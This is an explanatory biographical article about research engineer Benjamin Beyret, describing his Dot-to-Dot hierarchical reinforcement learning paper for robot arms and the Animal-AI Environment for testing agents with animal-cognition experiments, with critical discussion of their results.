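# Benjamin Beyret: research engineer and co-creator of the Animal-AI Environment

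## Career, institutions and collaborators

Benjamin Beyret is a research engineer and one of the creators of the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena where researchers give AI programs the kinds of tests that psychologists give animals. He worked on it at Imperial College London in 2019 and 2020, in a project of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI), a research institute at the University of Cambridge with a branch at Imperial. The same team ran the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition held in the arena. Beyret is also first author of a robotics paper on training a simulated robot to reach a distant goal by reaching nearer ones first. He later joined DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

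Beyret's papers and code are public and fairly detailed, but there is little public information about him beyond a short staff profile, a few affiliations and some author lists.

### From Imperial to DeepMind

The first dated item is *Dot-to-Dot*, the robotics paper by Beyret, Shafti and Faisal, which came out as a preprint in April 2019. All three give the Brain and Behaviour Lab in Imperial's Department of Computing as their address. This shows where Beyret did the work, but not whether he was a student, an employee or a visitor.

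Work on Animal-AI was under way in the same month. Ecosyste.ms' *AnimalAI-Olympics*, a catalogue entry for the competition's code repository, lists "beyretb" as the owner and 30 April 2019 as the creation date. A day later the AI company GoodAI, a partner in the competition, announced in *Animal-AI Olympics, training environment released!* (2019) that entrants could download the software and start training. According to the appendix of Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), the paper that introduced the arena, its source code is in a second repository under the same account. The team therefore published its code through Beyret's own account rather than an institution's. This suggests that he had a major role in the engineering, though he may not have written all the code.

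The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) lists Beyret as "Research Assistant (Imperial), 2019 -2020" on its page for *Challenge Accepted* (2019), a short article by McGill, Beyret and Halina about the Animal-AI Olympics competition. (McGill is Matthew Crosby, the competition's leader, whose surname differs between LCFI's site and his papers.) According to Beyret's LCFI profile, his job was to develop the competition as a benchmark for current AI, especially deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. The profile lists his tools as Unity, a commercial video game engine; ML-Agents, Unity's add-on for connecting a game scene to a learning algorithm; the programming languages C# and Python; and TensorFlow, Google's software library for neural networks.

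The profile's last line lists him as a research engineer at DeepMind. It is undated, so his move there can only be placed in 2020 or later. Google also credits a Benjamin Beyret as a contributor to Gemini 2.5, a family of AI models it released in 2025. This is almost certainly the same person, since the name is uncommon and the employer matches. His role is unclear from the credit, because Google counts more than 3,000 people in the Gemini effort and lists the contributors in random order.

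No public source seems to give his degrees, any job before 2019, the date he started at DeepMind or his duties there. He also does not seem to have made a public statement on AI safety or risks from AI. The closest is a passage in *Dot-to-Dot*, where Beyret and colleagues warn that people may trust a robot less if they cannot tell how its actions relate to their own behaviour, and that the interaction may become less safe and less efficient. The passage was written jointly and concerns humans and robots working side by side, so it is weak evidence of his personal position on AI risk.

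### Publications

The computer science bibliography dblp lists five items under *Benjamin Beyret*, all from 2019. They represent four works, since two are versions of *Dot-to-Dot*. Beyret is first author of two of the works, and the other two are about the competition. *The Animal-AI Olympics* (2019), by Crosby, Beyret and Marta Halina, is the one-page article that LCFI files under "Challenge Accepted". The longer *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (2020), by Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, describes the tests and reports the results.

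| Work | Where it appeared | Beyret's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Dot-to-Dot* | Preprint, April 2019; IROS robotics conference, 2019 | First of three |
| *The Animal-AI Environment* | Preprint, September 2019 | First of six |
| *The Animal-AI Olympics* | *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019 | Second of three |
| *The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* | Competition track of the NeurIPS 2019 machine learning conference; proceedings published in 2020 | Second of six |

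The same six people wrote both of the longer Animal-AI papers, but their names appear in a different order. Beyret is listed first and Crosby last on the software paper, while Crosby is first and Beyret second on the paper about the tests and results. By convention, the first author in computer science is usually the person who did the most hands-on work, so Beyret may have led the software and Crosby the competition, though author order is only weak evidence of who did what.

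The bibliography may be missing a paper. In November 2020, in *AI & animals*, the European Animal Research Association described an analysis by researchers at Imperial, Cambridge and DeepMind. They argued that human common sense rests on basic capacities that other animals share, so research on animal cognition can guide the design of tasks for AI. The association did not name the researchers, but Beyret was probably one of them, because the subject and institutions match those of the Animal-AI group.

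### The Leverhulme Centre and the project's funders

The Arch Mission Foundation's biography of Henry Shevlin, an LCFI researcher, describes LCFI as an institute for exploring the impact of artificial intelligence. IAI's biography of Marta Halina, another LCFI researcher, emphasizes the nature of intelligence and the study of machines, humans and other animals together. Animal-AI belongs to this second area of work. Shevlin's biography also mentions LCFI's Kinds of Intelligence project, an attempt to map the space of possible intelligences. Crosby held his research fellowship on that project.

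Beyret's post at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (LCFI) was part of a project on the exchange of ideas between biology and AI. According to the centre, the project started from abilities that simple organisms had and AI then lacked: understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight, learning from one example, exploring intelligently and coping with the unexpected. To test such abilities, the project turned to comparative cognition, the experimental study of mental abilities across animal species. In a typical experiment, the researcher lets an animal get used to a piece of apparatus, trains it until it reliably solves a simple task, and then changes something. An animal that has learnt only to repeat a successful movement will now fail, but one that has learnt something more general may succeed.

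Most AI benchmarks of the time lacked that second step. Their designers often drew the test problems from the same source as the training problems, so a high score didn't show whether a system had learnt anything it could use in other settings. This complaint motivated the whole Animal-AI project, including the decision to keep the competition's tests secret from entrants.

Cambridge's repository entry for *The Animal-AI Olympics* lists two charities, the Leverhulme Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, as sponsors. GoodAI reports in *Animal olympics results* that it also supported the competition, which it says LCFI, Imperial and Cambridge organised.

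### Collaborators

Beyret is the only author who worked on both the robotics paper and the Animal-AI papers. His co-authors fall into two groups, one from robotics and one that mixes computer scientists with people who study animals.

**Aldo Faisal** leads the Brain and Behaviour Lab and is the last author of *Dot-to-Dot*. His affiliations on the paper include computing, bioengineering and a doctoral training centre in AI for healthcare. **Ali Shafti**, the second author, worked in the same lab on robots that cooperate with people. He, Faisal and Pavel Orlov had just built a robotic system that helps a person reach and grasp objects by following their gaze. Beyret and colleagues borrow its idea of an "action grammar", in which a complex movement is a sequence of simpler ones, and suggest that system as a good candidate for trying their method on a real robot.

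In April 2020, the podcast Many Minds introduced **Matthew Crosby** as a postdoctoral researcher at Imperial who had been "spearheading" the competition. His other writing from those years is largely philosophical. In one article he discusses Alan Turing's proposal to replace the question of whether machines can think with a practical test, and argues for tests from animal cognition. He too went to DeepMind. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Matthew McGill* lists him there as a senior research scientist.

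**Murray Shanahan** and **José Hernández-Orallo** co-authored both six-author papers. Shanahan, whose field is cognitive robotics, ran the Imperial lab where Crosby worked. Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, studies how to measure intelligence in machines. In 2017 he argued that AI evaluation should measure abilities instead of performance on particular tasks. Beyret and colleagues build on that argument when they object that most existing benchmarks don't identify the skill they are supposed to measure.

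**Marta Halina** is a philosopher of science and a co-author of all three Animal-AI papers. According to her University of Cambridge profile, she received her doctorate from the University of California, San Diego, in 2013 and moved to Cambridge in 2014. She mainly studies how people can best understand nonhuman minds, "whether those of animals or artificial systems". Much of her work is about method, especially what researchers can justifiably conclude about an animal's mind from an experiment.

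**Lucy Cheke** brought experience of running such experiments. She is Professor of Experimental Psychology at Cambridge and co-directs the Animal-AI initiative, according to *Lucy Cheke*, her profile at the university's centre for human-inspired AI (CHIA). She had already spent years adapting tests from one species to another, a speciality described in the OECD's speaker biography, also titled *Lucy Cheke*, and particularly well suited to the project. She used a memory task for food-storing birds, which tests what they remember about what they hid, where and when, to look for memory deficits in people. She also gave children a cause-and-effect task designed for rooks.

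Several of these people kept the project going after Beyret left. Crosby, Halina, Hernández-Orallo and Cheke co-wrote a later paper on the environment with Voudouris, Slater and colleagues (2023), but Beyret and Shanahan did not.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Both of Beyret's first-author papers use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by trial and error with a numerical reward for what it does. A dog learns to fetch a ball in much the same way. It sees the ball land, tries something, and sometimes gets a biscuit. Nobody tells it which movements earned the biscuit, so it has to find out by repetition.

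The program in the dog's place is the *agent*. At each time step *t* it receives an observation *oₜ*, perhaps a camera image or the position of a robot's gripper. It chooses an action *aₜ* and then receives a reward *rₜ*. The rule that turns observations into actions is the *policy*, usually written π, and in Beyret's work it is a neural network. Over one attempt at the task, an *episode*, the rewards add up to a total:

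*R = r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T*

Training adjusts the network to increase the expected value of *R*. Most algorithms also count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones. The designer can tell the agent what to do only through the reward, and the agent may collect it in a way the designer didn't have in mind. For example, a dog that gets a biscuit for coming back with a ball may learn to pick up whichever ball is closest.

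*The Animal-AI Environment* uses Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. PPO addresses a common failure in which one lucky or unlucky batch of experience changes the agent's policy so much that earlier learning is lost. For each action the agent took, PPO divides the action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. If the action turned out better than expected, training raises this ratio, but increases beyond a limit, commonly 1.2, do not improve the score that training tries to maximize. So if the old policy chose a certain turn half the time and the turn worked well, raising that figure above 60 per cent in a single update would not improve the score further. A corresponding limit applies when training lowers the probability of actions that turned out worse than expected.

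An agent may never learn a task if its reward is *sparse*, coming only after a long series of correct actions. One remedy is a *curriculum*, a sequence of training tasks that gets harder as the agent improves, much as a dog owner might throw a ball two metres at first and then gradually farther. In the Animal-AI experiments, the researchers write the curriculum by hand, adding more walls to the arena once the agent can handle the existing ones. In *Dot-to-Dot*, one part of the system sets nearby goals for another part to reach, without a hand-written curriculum.

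## Dot-to-Dot: teaching a robot arm through intermediate goals

Dot-to-Dot is a method for training a simulated robot to move objects. One neural network picks a nearby place for the object to go, a second network moves the robot to get it there, and the two repeat this until the object reaches its final destination. The name comes from the children's puzzle in which joining the dots produces a picture. Beyret and colleagues hoped the method would solve the problem of sparse rewards and make it easier for people to tell what a trained robot is trying to do.

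### Sparse rewards and opaque decisions

Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the paper's robot tasks in *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) as a challenge for other researchers. In one task, an arm has to push a box to a target on a table. At each time step the reward is 0 if the box is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. An untrained arm hardly ever gets the box there, so nearly all its attempts earn the same score.

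One remedy is to reward partial progress, for instance each centimetre the box moves towards the target. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, tried several simple rewards of this kind on similar tasks, but none worked. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, perhaps because pushing it the wrong way reduced the reward. More elaborate rewards can succeed, but designing them takes expertise. One that other researchers had designed for stacking bricks had five terms, which they had to weight carefully against each other.

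The second problem is that a deep neural network turns observations into movements using many numerical weights, and someone working next to the robot can't tell from those weights why it moved left.

Beyret and colleagues addressed both problems with *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, in which an upper-level policy breaks a task into smaller ones and the lower level carries them out. This idea was well established by 2019. In some versions, the upper level chooses among separate skills. Dot-to-Dot instead gives targets to a single lower-level policy, so the robot can use what it learns about pushing a box in one part of a task in every other part.

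### DDPG and Hindsight Experience Replay

Dot-to-Dot relies on two existing techniques. One is Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients (DDPG), which *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (2015) introduced for actions that vary continuously, such as how far to move a gripper. DDPG trains two networks. The *actor* is the policy and chooses the action. The *critic* estimates *Q(o, a)*, the total future reward to expect after taking action *a* in response to observation *o*. Training moves the critic's estimate for each step towards

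*y = rₜ + γ Q(oₜ₊₁, π(oₜ₊₁))*

The critic's target is the reward just received plus γ times the critic's own estimate for the next step, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If γ is 0.98, the reward is −1 and the estimate is −5, the target is −1 + 0.98 × (−5) = −5.9. Training also adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates more highly. But if every attempt fails, the critic gives all actions about the same low rating, and the actor has no direction in which to improve.

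The other technique, Hindsight Experience Replay (HER), lets a robot learn from failed attempts. Andrychowicz and colleagues explain it with a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. The shot would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so the player has learned how to hit that spot. HER takes a stored attempt, replaces the intended goal with a place the object actually reached, recalculates the rewards, and trains on both the altered record and the original. The altered record is still accurate about the physics, since a box slides the same way whatever the robot was aiming for. HER needs an algorithm that can learn from old experience gathered under other goals. DDPG can do this, but PPO in its usual form learns only from fresh experience.

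Andrychowicz and colleagues tested HER on a toy puzzle in which an agent flips one bit at a time until a string of zeros and ones matches a target, with no reward for partial matches. A standard algorithm could solve strings of up to 13 bits, which have about 8,000 possible settings. With HER, it solved strings of up to 50 bits, which have about a quadrillion. On three robot tasks, DDPG failed without HER and succeeded almost perfectly with it.

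### How the two policies work together

Dot-to-Dot's high-level policy, π₁, takes the current observation and the real goal and proposes a *sub-goal*. The low-level policy, π₀, takes the observation and the sub-goal and chooses a movement. Each attempt has a fixed number of stages, one per sub-goal. In each stage, π₀ has a fixed number of time steps to move the object to the sub-goal. π₁ then proposes the next one, whether or not the object reached the last.

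At the start of training π₁ has no basis for a sensible proposal, so the early sub-goals are random:

*sgᵢ = agᵢ + N(0, σ)*

Here *agᵢ*, the "achieved goal", is where the object is at the start of stage *i*, and *N(0, σ)* is a random displacement from a bell curve centred on zero. A larger σ gives larger displacements. In the pushing task, the sub-goal is a random spot near the box, chosen without regard to the real target. The robot's curriculum starts with these short pushes, and the choice of sub-goals passes gradually to π₁ as it learns.

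The last sub-goal of an attempt is always the real goal. Beyret and colleagues also tried leaving the real goal out while the robot explored, but training became inefficient. They think this was because the robot never attempted the task itself.

Both policies learn with HER, and the paper gives an example with five sub-goals, *sg₀* to *sg₄*. The example has no measurements, so suppose the box moves along a straight line and the real goal, *g*, is at 30 cm. At observation *o₂* the box is at 4 cm and π₁ proposes 12 cm as *sg₂*. The arm pushes badly and the box stops at 6 cm, which becomes *ag₃*. The ordinary training record for π₁ would be (*sg₂*, *o₂*, *g*), which means it proposed 12 cm when the box was at 4 cm and the goal was at 30 cm. If the attempt failed, that record is of little use. HER changes it to (*sg₂*, *o₂*, *ag₃*), as if the goal had been 6 cm, so the attempt counts as a success.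 The low-level policy can also learn from the push as a successful way to move the box from 4 cm to 6 cm.

In this example π₁ learns that proposing 12 cm gets the box to 6 cm. So if the arm tends to push short, π₁ may learn to propose sub-goals beyond where the box needs to go. These sub-goals would get the box to the right place without accurately predicting where it will end up. Plappert and colleagues had suggested a different form of relabelling, which would also replace the upper level's proposed sub-goal in the record with the place the object reached. That would keep sub-goals closer to what the robot does, though they warned that it could make training unstable.

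### Results in simulation

Beyret and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In FetchPush, a model of the Fetch robot arm pushes a box across a table with its gripper locked shut. In FetchPickAndPlace, the arm has to grasp the box and carry it to a target that may be in the air. In HandManipulateBlock, a model of the Shadow Hand, a robotic hand with 24 joints, has to turn a block to a given orientation. The hand is much harder to control than the arm because each action consists of 20 numbers instead of four.

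They compared Dot-to-Dot with DDPG alone and with HER on the two arm tasks, running the training from five random starting points (seeds). Dot-to-Dot learned slightly more slowly than HER on FetchPush and slightly faster on FetchPickAndPlace. As expected from the 2017 results, DDPG alone did not succeed at either task in the time allowed.

These differences are too small to show that the hierarchy sped up learning, and Beyret and colleagues describe the training times as equivalent to those of existing methods. The tasks may have been too short for sub-goals to help much. The table is small, so the arm episodes in the paper have only one intermediate sub-goal before the real goal. The comparison also leaves out the two hierarchical methods that Beyret and colleagues consider closest to theirs, so it doesn't show whether Dot-to-Dot was better than other ways of setting sub-goals.

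In the paper's still frames of the trained policies, the sub-goal in both arm tasks is about halfway between the box and the target, and the arm reaches it. In FetchPush the sub-goals are also on the tabletop, although nothing in the program required this. During training they could land inside the table or in the air, but those proposals earned low rewards, so π₁ learned to avoid them. In the hand episode, time runs out on the first sub-goal when the hand has turned the block only part of the way, but the block still reaches the final orientation. This suggests that a missed sub-goal can still help, but this is one episode, and the paper gives no success rate for the hand.

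### The claim of explainability

Beyret and colleagues changed the paper's title during 2019. According to dblp, the preprint was called *Dot-to-Dot: Achieving Structured Robotic Manipulation through Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The revised version of 11 August dropped the reference to structured manipulation and used the phrase "Explainable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning". IROS had accepted the paper on 20 June and held its conference in Macau that November. The reason for the change is unclear, but the new title emphasizes explainability, the part of the paper with the least evidence.

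That evidence is mainly a pair of heatmaps. Beyret and colleagues placed the box and its target at opposite corners of the FetchPush table and divided the table into a grid. For each cell they calculated the high-level critic's value, *Q(o, sg, g)*, which estimates how well the attempt will go if π₁ chooses that cell as the sub-goal. π₁ proposes the point with the highest value. After one round of training, the values were similar across the table, though slightly higher near the target. After full training they varied much more, and the highest were in the middle of the table, between the box and the target.

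The map is easy to read at a glance and shows where the robot will try to send the box next. Beyret and colleagues also conclude that the agent has learned a notion of distance that accounts for friction and the dynamics of pushing. One layout of the table is weak evidence for this. A policy that had learned only to aim for the halfway point would produce much the same map, and the researchers did not report varying the friction to see whether the map changed.

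The map also covers only the upper level. It can't explain why the arm approaches the box from a particular side, because π₀ is still an ordinary neural network. The map also depends on the task being nearly flat. A target in the air needs a third dimension, and a block's orientation is even harder to draw. Beyret and colleagues acknowledge that the sub-goals are harder to see in the hand task.

More importantly, they did not test the explanations on people. This omission was common in the field. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counted 238 papers on the subject, of which only 55 included a user study. But an explanation may not help the people who receive it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) cites earlier work in which people found an agent's numerical rewards and costs overwhelming when the task was complex. A heatmap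 is easier to take in than a list of numbers, so it might do better. The 2026 paper also describes a teaching method in which people watch demonstrations of a robot's policy, take tests on it and get further demonstrations if they answer wrongly. Researchers could test Dot-to-Dot's explanations in a similar way, by showing people the sub-goal and asking them to predict the robot's next movement.

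Beyret and colleagues also didn't try the method on a physical robot, though they said they wanted to. Andrychowicz and colleagues had tested HER on a real Fetch arm. Their pick-and-place policy, trained in simulation, succeeded in only two of five trials because it was too sensitive to small errors in the estimated position of the box. After they retrained it with random errors added to its observations, it succeeded in all five.

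### Later work

Faisal's lab continued to work on hierarchy, but mostly in a different form. *Semantic RL with Action Grammars* (2019) and a second paper that October looked for recurring sequences in an agent's actions and treated each sequence as a single, larger action. In the second paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Structured Hierarchical Grammar Representations of Actions*, Christodoulou, Lange and colleagues (2019) cite Dot-to-Dot for the idea that people find high-level actions easier to understand. They also adapted hindsight to their method by storing each larger action a second time as separate moves, and each series of moves that formed a larger action a second time as that action. Their agent outperformed the same algorithm without larger actions in 19 of 20 Atari games. They did not test it on robots or measure whether people understood it better.

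The lab has also studied people working with a physical robot, but without sub-goals. In *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (Tjomsland, Shafti and Faisal, 2019), a person and a learning agent play a game in which they tilt a tray to roll a ball into a hole, each controlling one direction of tilt. After about half an hour of practice, five of ten participants did about as well with the agent as with a human expert. The other five, whose teams had reached the hole at most once in the first 500 steps, did worse. This is the same sparse-reward problem, and nearer goals might have helped. *Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020) extended the study to examine how people and agents adapt to each other. Neither paper cites Dot-to-Dot, and there seems to be no published trial of the method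 on a real robot.

Elsewhere, researchers have mostly cited Dot-to-Dot as an early example of explainable reinforcement learning, but they classify it differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it among methods that split the reward into parts, an odd fit because Dot-to-Dot splits the task, not the reward. Saulières, whose survey appeared in a journal in October 2026, puts it among policies that are understandable by design, but notes that researchers developed hierarchical methods to improve performance, not explainability. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (2022) cites Dot-to-Dot and adds a more direct explanation by estimating the probability of success for each smaller task and for the whole task.

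The simulated tasks have lasted better than the 2019 results. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (2025) still uses the Fetch arm and Shadow Hand with the same all-or-nothing rewards, but gets past the early failures by giving the agent a few demonstrations. In some newer hierarchical robot systems, the upper level selects a skill linked to a written instruction instead of a point in space. A person can then read what the robot is about to do, even in tasks where a map of the tabletop would not help.

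## The Animal-AI Environment: building animal experiments in software

*Dot-to-Dot* tested each robot on the task it had trained for, as did most reinforcement learning research of the time. Five months later, in September 2019, Beyret and five co-authors criticised this practice and presented an alternative they had built, the Animal-AI Environment. Researchers can use this software to rebuild animal experiments out of walls, ramps, boxes and balls of food, then see how an agent copes with a situation it has not met before.

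### Abilities instead of tasks

By 2019, AI had beaten people at Atari games, Go and StarCraft II, but Beyret and colleagues argue that the test problems were usually similar to the training problems. Some newer benchmarks, such as the arcade-style game CoinRun, tested agents on levels they had not seen, but these were still variations on the training levels.

They also complained that when a benchmark contained many games, researchers often retrained the algorithm for each one, so a good average score did not mean that any single agent could play them all. Another complaint was that benchmark designers avoided tasks that looked like toy problems, even ones that no AI could solve.

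Most importantly, Beyret and colleagues shared Hernández-Orallo's objection that benchmarks tested performance on tasks instead of abilities, a distinction Hernández-Orallo had drawn in *AI Evaluation* (2014). *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates the difference with mazes. A performance-oriented test gives the agent's score on a particular set of mazes, while a capability-oriented test estimates its maze-solving ability, taking into account how demanding each maze is. If one agent solves 90 per cent of an easy set and another solves 60 per cent of a hard set, the percentages alone don't show which is better at mazes.

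The Animal-AI team sorted its tests by the skill each was meant to require, but had no common scale for how much of that skill a test demanded. Later researchers have tried to build such scales. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rates the demands of questions from common AI benchmarks and uses the ratings to predict whether a system will succeed on new questions.

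Comparing abilities is also difficult when systems do very different things. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) point out in *Just aware enough* that crows and octopuses need different tests, and doubt that one rigid set of tests could suit both a swarm of delivery robots and a language model. Animal-AI largely avoids this problem by giving every agent the same simulated body, but its results apply only to agents that can control that body.

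### How animal experiments shaped the design

In a radial maze, a standard test of spatial memory, a rat looks for food in eight arms that lead out from a central area. A rat that keeps going back down arms it has already explored is probably not remembering where it has been. Beyret and colleagues use experiments like this to explain three principles:

1. The animal already has the basic abilities that the task takes for granted, such as moving, recognising shapes and wanting food.
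2. Beyond those basics, success requires the skill under investigation, in this case spatial memory.
3. The experimenter removes or controls anything else that could explain the result, such as a scent trail that would let the rat solve the maze without remembering anything.

Unlike a laboratory rat, an untrained neural network does not start out able to move around or interested in food. The team therefore provided a training arena, which they call a playground, with the same kinds of objects as the tests. A reward for collecting food takes the place of appetite. The easiest tests contain only food, so researchers can check that an agent will fetch it before they interpret its failure on a harder test.

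Researchers can resize, rotate and combine the objects to copy established apparatus and make tests that require a particular skill. Food is always a ball because a ball can roll out of sight. The agent must also be new to the test, so the competition's tests were secret. Crosby and colleagues add that animal researchers commonly record only an animal's first attempt in a new set-up and test the same skill in several set-ups.

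Because of the concern about other explanations, the team used a small, plain arena and gave the agent a simple body. A crow might fail a tool-use test because the tool is awkward to hold, but the Animal-AI agent has nothing to hold tools with and can only push. The team also simplified the software over time. According to the version history published by Animal-AI Olympics, one update removed several unnecessary objects. *The Objects*, a guide to the arena's contents, says the same version gave movable objects fixed textures to make them easier to tell apart from immovable ones. Most tests use grey walls and pink ramps, so an agent is less likely to fail because it has mistaken one for the other.

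Animal researchers often intervene during a trial, for example by ending it as soon as the animal has picked one of two options. Experimenters can't do this in Animal-AI, where everything follows from the initial layout. Crosby and colleagues instead force a choice by starting the agent on a raised platform. Once it drops down on one side, it can't climb back up to try the other.

### Inside the arena

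The software has two parts. A simulator, built with the Unity game engine, draws the arena and calculates how everything in it moves. A Python library passes images and actions between the simulator and the learning algorithm. This library is almost identical to Unity's ML-Agents package. The team's one addition lets researchers change the arena's contents between episodes, which makes it easy to train an agent on a curriculum.

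The arena is a square of 40 by 40 units, each roughly a metre, with a tiled floor and a wooden fence around it. The agent is a ball one unit across. At each step it can push itself forwards, backwards or not at all, and it can turn left, turn right or keep its heading, which gives nine possible actions. Each turn is 6 degrees, so a full rotation takes 60 steps.

The agent sees the arena through a single forward-facing camera. Researchers can set the image size anywhere from 4 × 4 to 512 × 512 pixels. The competition used 84 × 84, which, with three colour values per pixel, gives the agent 21,168 numbers at every step. The agent also receives its own speed in three directions, but not its position or a map. If food rolls behind a wall, nothing in the agent's observations shows that it is still there.

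There are seven classes of object. Walls, ramps and tunnels stay where they are, and walls and tunnels can be transparent. Cardboard boxes and stick-like L and U shapes move when the agent pushes them, so it can use them as tools. The remaining classes are food and zones, which carry the rewards:

- A green ball is worth its own diameter and ends the episode.
- A gold ball is also worth its diameter, but the episode continues while there is other food to collect.
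- A red ball costs its diameter and ends the episode.
- A red zone on the floor costs 1 and ends the episode, like a trap or a hole.
- An orange zone takes away a little reward for each step the agent spends on it, like an electrified floor.

Every step also costs 1/*T*, where *T* is the time limit in steps. If *F* is the total from food and zones and the episode lasts *n* steps, the agent's reward is

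*R = F − n/T*

With a limit of 250 steps, an agent that reaches a green ball of diameter 2 after 100 steps scores 2 − 100/250 = 1.6. An agent that never finds it scores −1. Voudouris and colleagues, who describe a later version of the software, compare the penalty for each step to hunger, since animal researchers often withhold food before an experiment so that the animal will hurry to find some.

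Researchers can also switch off the lights, which turns the camera image black. The equivalent in an animal laboratory would be putting a screen between the animal and the apparatus. An agent that has to cross the arena in the dark must have kept some record of what was there.

### One test, line by line

A researcher describes each arena in a short text file. Beyret and colleagues published several of these files, including one for the easiest level of the curriculum in their maze experiment. The table shows its main lines, slightly abbreviated. The *x* coordinate runs from left to right, *y* is height and *z* runs from the near side to the far side.

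| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `t: 250` | The episode lasts at most 250 steps. |
| `name: Wall` | The arena contains an opaque wall. |
| `positions: {x: -1, y: 0, z: 10}` | The wall stands on the floor, 10 units from the near side. A value of −1 means "random", so it may be anywhere from left to right. |
| `rotations: [90]` | The wall runs across the arena from left to right. |
| `sizes: {x: 1, y: 5, z: 9}` | It is 1 unit thick, 5 high and 9 long. |
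| `name: GoodGoal` | The arena contains a green ball of food. |
| `positions: {x: -1, y: 0, z: 35}` | The food is near the far side, at a random point from left to right. |
| `sizes: {x: 2, y: 2, z: 2}` | Its diameter is 2, so it is worth 2. |
| `name: Agent` | The next line applies to the agent. |
| `positions: {x: -1, y: 1, z: 5}` | The agent starts near the near side, also at a random point from left to right. |

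Anything the file leaves out is random, so the wall's colour and the agent's starting direction can change between episodes. The wall covers less than a quarter of the arena's width, which often leaves a clear path to the food.

The researcher could turn this into what animal researchers call a detour task by changing `Wall` to `WallTransparent` and making the wall longer. The agent would then see the food but have to move away from the direct route to reach it. Adding the line `blackouts: [-20]` would switch the lights off and on every 20 steps.

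According to *Arena Configuration Files*, the competition's guide to the format, the program adds objects in the order the file lists them. It tries up to 20 times to find a free spot for each object with a random value, and leaves the object out if it fails. In a crowded arena, food at the end of a long file might therefore not appear. In a harder level of the maze curriculum, Beyret and colleagues list the food before the 14 walls, probably for this reason.

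### The maze experiment

To show how researchers might use the arena, Beyret and colleagues trained two agents with the same algorithm, PPO, and the same settings. One practised on randomly varied mazes with a 2×2 layout. The other trained without mazes, on a curriculum that began with one wall and added one or two more at each level, all placed at random. It moved up a level whenever it succeeded in 85 per cent of 600 episodes.

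The researchers ran the training from four random starting points and selected the best agent of each kind. They then tested these two agents on four types of maze:

| Test maze | 2×2 agent: success | 2×2 agent: average reward | Curriculum agent: success | Curriculum agent: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 99% | 1.82 | 64% | 0.70 |
| 3×3 | 78% | 1.18 | 70% | 0.92 |
| Scrambled | 55% | 0.51 | 53% | 0.40 |
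| Circular | 41% | 0.12 | 39% | 0.03 |

Beyret and colleagues emphasise that the 2×2 agent's success rate fell by 58 percentage points between the 2×2 and circular mazes, while the curriculum agent's fell by only 25. They also note that the two agents had nearly the same success rate on the circular maze.

But the curriculum agent did not do best on any type of maze, and its success rate fell less mainly because it started lower. The 2×2 mazes were as new to it as the other three types, so its fall from 64 to 39 per cent does not show how well it moved from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones. The fall may only show that circular mazes are harder. Comparing the agent's success in its training arenas with its success in the mazes would better measure what carried over from training.

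The 2×2 agent also earned higher rewards. If every failure was a timeout, with a reward of −1, the rewards and step cost imply that its successful attempts in the circular mazes took roughly 27 per cent of the time limit on average, compared with about 36 per cent for the curriculum agent. Training on one kind of maze therefore seems to have taught the agent something useful about the others, despite the researchers' concern that such training might not produce transferable skills.

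The gaps on the scrambled and circular mazes are too small to interpret. Beyret and colleagues do not report how many test episodes they ran, but even with 1,000 per agent, a difference of two percentage points could easily be due to chance. They also tested only one agent of each kind. Reinforcement learning can give quite different results from different random starting points, so another pair might have reversed the order.

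The experiment is also narrower than the radial maze that inspired it. According to the settings in the paper's appendix, the agents' networks had no memory from one step to the next, so the agents could react to what the camera showed but could not remember which corridors they had already tried. The results therefore concern finding a way through a maze by sight, not spatial memory. Beyret and colleagues call the experiment a toy example and say that valid conclusions would need more extensive tests.

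### Algorithm and training set

Animal-AI lets researchers train their agents on any arenas they like. Beyret and colleagues wanted people to experiment with training, because nobody knew which arenas would teach an agent the most. The drawback is that an agent's score depends on both its algorithm and its training arenas. In an ordinary benchmark, everyone trains on the same problems, so the algorithm is a plausible reason for a higher score.

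They give the example of one agent trained with PPO on curriculum *A* and another trained with a different algorithm, Rainbow, on curriculum *B*. Suppose PPO succeeds on 70 per cent of the tests and Rainbow on 60. PPO looks better by 10 points. But if Rainbow would have reached 75 per cent after training on *A*, the difference breaks down like this:

*70 − 60 = (70 − 75) + (75 − 60) = −5 + 15*

With the same training, PPO scores 5 points lower than Rainbow. Its original lead comes entirely from curriculum *A*, which raises Rainbow's score by 15 points. The researcher can't learn this from the two original scores and needs at least the third result.

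Comparative psychologists have a similar problem. An animal may do well in a test because of its species' evolutionary history, its upbringing or an earlier experiment, so researchers have to consider its past. Beyret and colleagues wanted users of their tests to disclose how they trained their agents. They also recommended testing each agent on many skills, since an agent that does well on only a few tests has probably overfitted or found a lucky solution.

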